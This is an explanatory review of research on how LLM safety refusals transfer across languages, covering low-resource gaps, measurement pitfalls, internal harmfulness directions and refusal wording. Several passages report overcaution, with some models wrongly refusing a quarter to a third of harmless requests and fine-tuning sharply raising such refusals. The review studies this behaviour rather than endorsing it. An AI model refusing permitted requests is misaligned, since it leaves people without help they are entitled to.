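The size of the gap depends on how researchers count confused answers. Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, so a confused answer in Tajik makes the model look less safe. Confused answers are usually harmless, so they make a model look safer in studies that count harmful answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined how models responded to harmful requests when they called no external tool. For two models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, about 97% of these responses were refusals. For a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion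 parameters, only about a fifth were refusals, and around three quarters showed that the model could not understand the request or answer in the language of the request.

This may be why a joint test by government AI safety institutes found a much smaller gap. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's, and every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. But many of the Telugu answers were judged harmless because they were unrelated to the question.

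There is much less evidence on commercial chatbots. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The test used only 14 requests per language, so these rates correspond to roughly 13 refusals in English and 5 in Igala. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

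### Newer models and harmless requests

Newer open models show no single pattern. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built harmful requests in 60 languages from 200 English ones. They also made harmless counterparts by replacing only the harmful words in each sentence. To give an invented example, "How do I forge a signature?" could become "How do I forge a horseshoe?"

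| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 8B, first version | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

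Olmo's results are what we would expect if refusals learned mainly in English carried over incompletely. Llama showed the reverse, giving more unsafe answers in English than in translation. The English requests were the originals, but the translated ones had also been rewritten, so language isn't the only difference between them. On a second set of 500 requests, Llama's two rates of unsafe answers were much closer, at 6.7% and 5.6%.

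Apertus 1.5 gave far fewer unsafe answers in translation than the first version, but refused about two and a half times as many harmless requests. *PowerBench* describes this as a general tendency, with models that refuse more harmful requests also tending to refuse more harmless ones. A low rate of unsafe answers in Korean could therefore mean that the model recognises harmful Korean requests, or just that it refuses readily.

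The wrongful refusal rates are probably overestimates. Native or fluent speakers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. When they didn't agree, it was often because a softened request still seemed harmful. If the 65% held for the whole set, GPT-OSS could in principle have refused only requests that a person would also question.

Neuwinger and colleagues also trained several models on refusals and harmless answers in up to 44 languages. Unsafe answers fell almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included. This is further evidence that refusal carries over to other languages, though here the training was not in English alone. In Olmo 3 7B, supervised fine-tuning cut unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.3% but raised wrongful refusals from 2.7% to 28.4%. DPO then reduced wrongful refusals to 19.8%.

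There is less evidence on how wrongful refusals differ between languages. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, models refused 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they were not refusing at random there. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewriting hateful text without the hate, a harmless request that contains many harmful words. The models wrongly refused much more often in Spanish than in Chinese, and text length didn't explain the difference. The paper suggests that the models may be less sensitive to toxic content in Chinese. If so, the lower refusal rate in Chinese would be due more to missing the hateful words than to understanding the request better.

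### Why refusal may carry over less well than reduced toxicity

English tuning made models less toxic in every language group tested, but finished chatbots refuse requests very unevenly across languages. One possible explanation is that refusing takes more steps. The model has to recognise the user's intent, which may not be obvious from any single word, and then give a different kind of answer from the one requested. Becoming less toxic only requires making certain content less likely, which the model can do without recognising intent.

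This explanation still needs testing, but studies of models' internal states suggest that refusal might often fail even when those states contain some sign that a request is harmful. Aziz and colleagues found a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in high-resource languages, then applied it to the other languages. In most languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, even in several where the model rarely refused. However, harmful requests scored lower overall in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model usually refuses.

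*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar split in a model tested in English and several Indian languages. In the middle layers, the direction for harmfulness was nearly the same in English as in the Indian languages (cosine similarity 0.90). The change that accompanied a refusal was largest in the later layers and almost at right angles to that direction. Languages generally share less in the later layers, so a model could detect harm equally well in Hindi and English but refuse less often in Hindi.

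Refusal, like the assistant persona, has a similar internal direction in many languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues and Ivanova together show that the similarity is weaker in languages with little safety training.

The contrast with toxicity may also be smaller than it seems. The toxicity experiment left out most low-resource languages, where refusal fails most. In the European languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, English refusal tuning cut harmful answers by 73% or more, while the average falls in toxicity ranged from 59% to 92%. The measures differ too much for a close comparison, but these figures don't suggest that refusal carries over less well than lower toxicity does between well-resourced languages.

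A fair test would start with a base model that has had no safety training. Researchers would tune one copy on English pairs that discourage toxic text and another on the same number of English pairs that reward refusal, then test both in the same languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. The test would also need to include harmless requests, to check that the second copy had learned when to refuse and not just to refuse more often.

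### The wording of refusals

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies refusals by the reason given and by features such as apologies, sympathy and alternatives. It applies these categories to 16 models' answers to 200 harmful prompts, apparently in English. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and only 3% put an explanation before the refusal. Around half of the models apologised little or not at all, so the familiar "I'm sorry, but I can't" is not universal in English.

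There is some evidence that models refuse in ways specific to the language. In the joint test, Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, while English ones began with "I cannot". Many of the Farsi refusals never stated a refusal outright. The annotator suggests that the models learned this from Farsi text, because a blunt refusal can seem impolite in Farsi. Some Cantonese answers told users that they shouldn't do something instead of saying that the model wouldn't help, and others moved straight to a legal alternative.

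Other refusals were as direct as the English ones. A Swahili example begins "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Vij and colleagues list French among the languages that avoid direct refusals, but one of their French examples opens with "Je ne peux pas" ("I cannot"). The Farsi annotator also noticed that one model's answers were mostly direct translations of its English ones, while the other model wrote independent answers, so refusals in the same language can be translated from English in one chatbot and not in another. These observations often come from a single annotator per language, and both models are now old.

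Krasnodębska and colleagues found that when GPT-OSS 20B refused a request, it almost always did so in English, whatever the language of the request, with the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

Training data can also spread the formula. For their dataset, Krasnodębska and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write refusals in each language and published one example from each. In 8 of the 11 languages other than English, the example contains an apology, then "but", then a statement that the model can't help. The Spanish one begins "Lo siento, pero no puedo" and the Polish one "Przepraszam, ale nie mogę". Both are ordinary phrases, so they don't prove English influence. But a model tuned on such examples would learn the formula directly from Spanish or Polish text.

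Unfamiliar wording can also distort measured refusal rates. In the joint test, the automated judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. In Japanese, it recognised only 67 of the 152 refusals that people found in one model's answers to the main set of harmful requests, and 150 of 224 in the other's. A survey using such a judge could count indirect refusals as compliance. This probably doesn't explain the gap that Aziz and colleagues found, because their judge agreed with people in 92.5% of 600 cases and wrongly reported a refusal more often than it missed one. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reduces the problem in French and German by searching for phrases taken from models' own refusals in those languages instead of translating an English list.
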